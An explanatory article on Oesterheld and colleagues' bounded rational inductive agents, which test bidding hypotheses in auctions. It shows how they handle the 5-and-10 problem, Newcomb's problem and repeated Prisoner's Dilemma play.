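A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 from its record at every test, so the agent may go on rejecting it.

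Suppose the agent faces the 5-and-10 problem in every round, with rewards scaled to 0.5 and 1. One hypothesis recommends the 10 and promises a reward of 1. Taking the 10 always yields that reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0, and the agent may reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore be 1 from some round onwards. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, so it must take the 10 in almost every round. Garrabrant's agent could take the 5 forever because nothing forced it to test its prediction that taking the 10 would go badly, whereas this agent must either act on the promise of a high reward or disprove it.

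Digits of pi work similarly. A hypothesis that always bets on the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2 will earn more than it promises on average, provided the agent's choice of when to test it is unrelated to the digits. The agent's estimates must then be at least about 1/2. The agent learns to bet on the digit when the sure payoff is below 1/2 and to take the sure payoff when it is above 1/2.

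### Who pays for the tests

Their first theorem is that such agents exist and need only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses they consider. The construction holds an auction in each round, where every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines the agent's choice and estimate, and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The total allowance paid out per round shrinks towards zero, so it doesn't inflate the agent's estimates for long, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time and can always save up for another test.

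Suppose that in every round there is an option the agent can efficiently recognise, and that it pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, where Lₜ is also easy to compute. Another theorem guarantees that the agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of Lₜ. The agent doesn't need to prove that the option pays this much, because some hypothesis will correctly predict that it does. In Newcomb's problem, agents of this kind learn to take only the big box. For the theorem to apply, the payoff must hold every time they do so, including in tests, so the predictor must be able to foresee the tests too.

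Testing a hypothesis means doing what it recommends, so exploration is still dangerous. If a hypothesis predicts a great reward for some ruinous action, the agent may have to take that action, and only the reward in that round counts in the theory. Oesterheld and colleagues also say that their agent need not bet sensibly at the start. They contrast this with Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, which is usually much harder to achieve.

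### Two learners in one game

When two of these agents play the same game repeatedly, each can secure at least the payoff that a single fixed action would guarantee. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, that guarantee is 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their guarantees, such as mutual cooperation, there are two BRIAs whose play settles as close to that pattern as desired.

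This is surprising because the agents care only about the current round, so they have no reason to fear retaliation. Suppose both usually cooperate and a hypothesis promises 2.5 for defecting. If the two agents happen to test defection in the same rounds, each gets only 1 every time, which is 1.5 less than promised, so both keep rejecting the hypothesis. Many standard learning methods instead calculate what defecting would have earned against the opponent's actual move. That is always 1 more than cooperating would have earned, so those methods end in mutual defection.

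The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but other pairs that meet the same two conditions settle close to mutual defection. If one agent tests defection while the other is cooperating, it gets a payoff of 3, and the hypothesis it was testing gains credit. Two FairBots cooperate because of their code, while cooperation between these agents also depends on when they run their tests. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether play converges to the equilibria of ordinary game theory, and whether a stronger version of their criterion could give agents coherent beliefs like those of a logical inductor.
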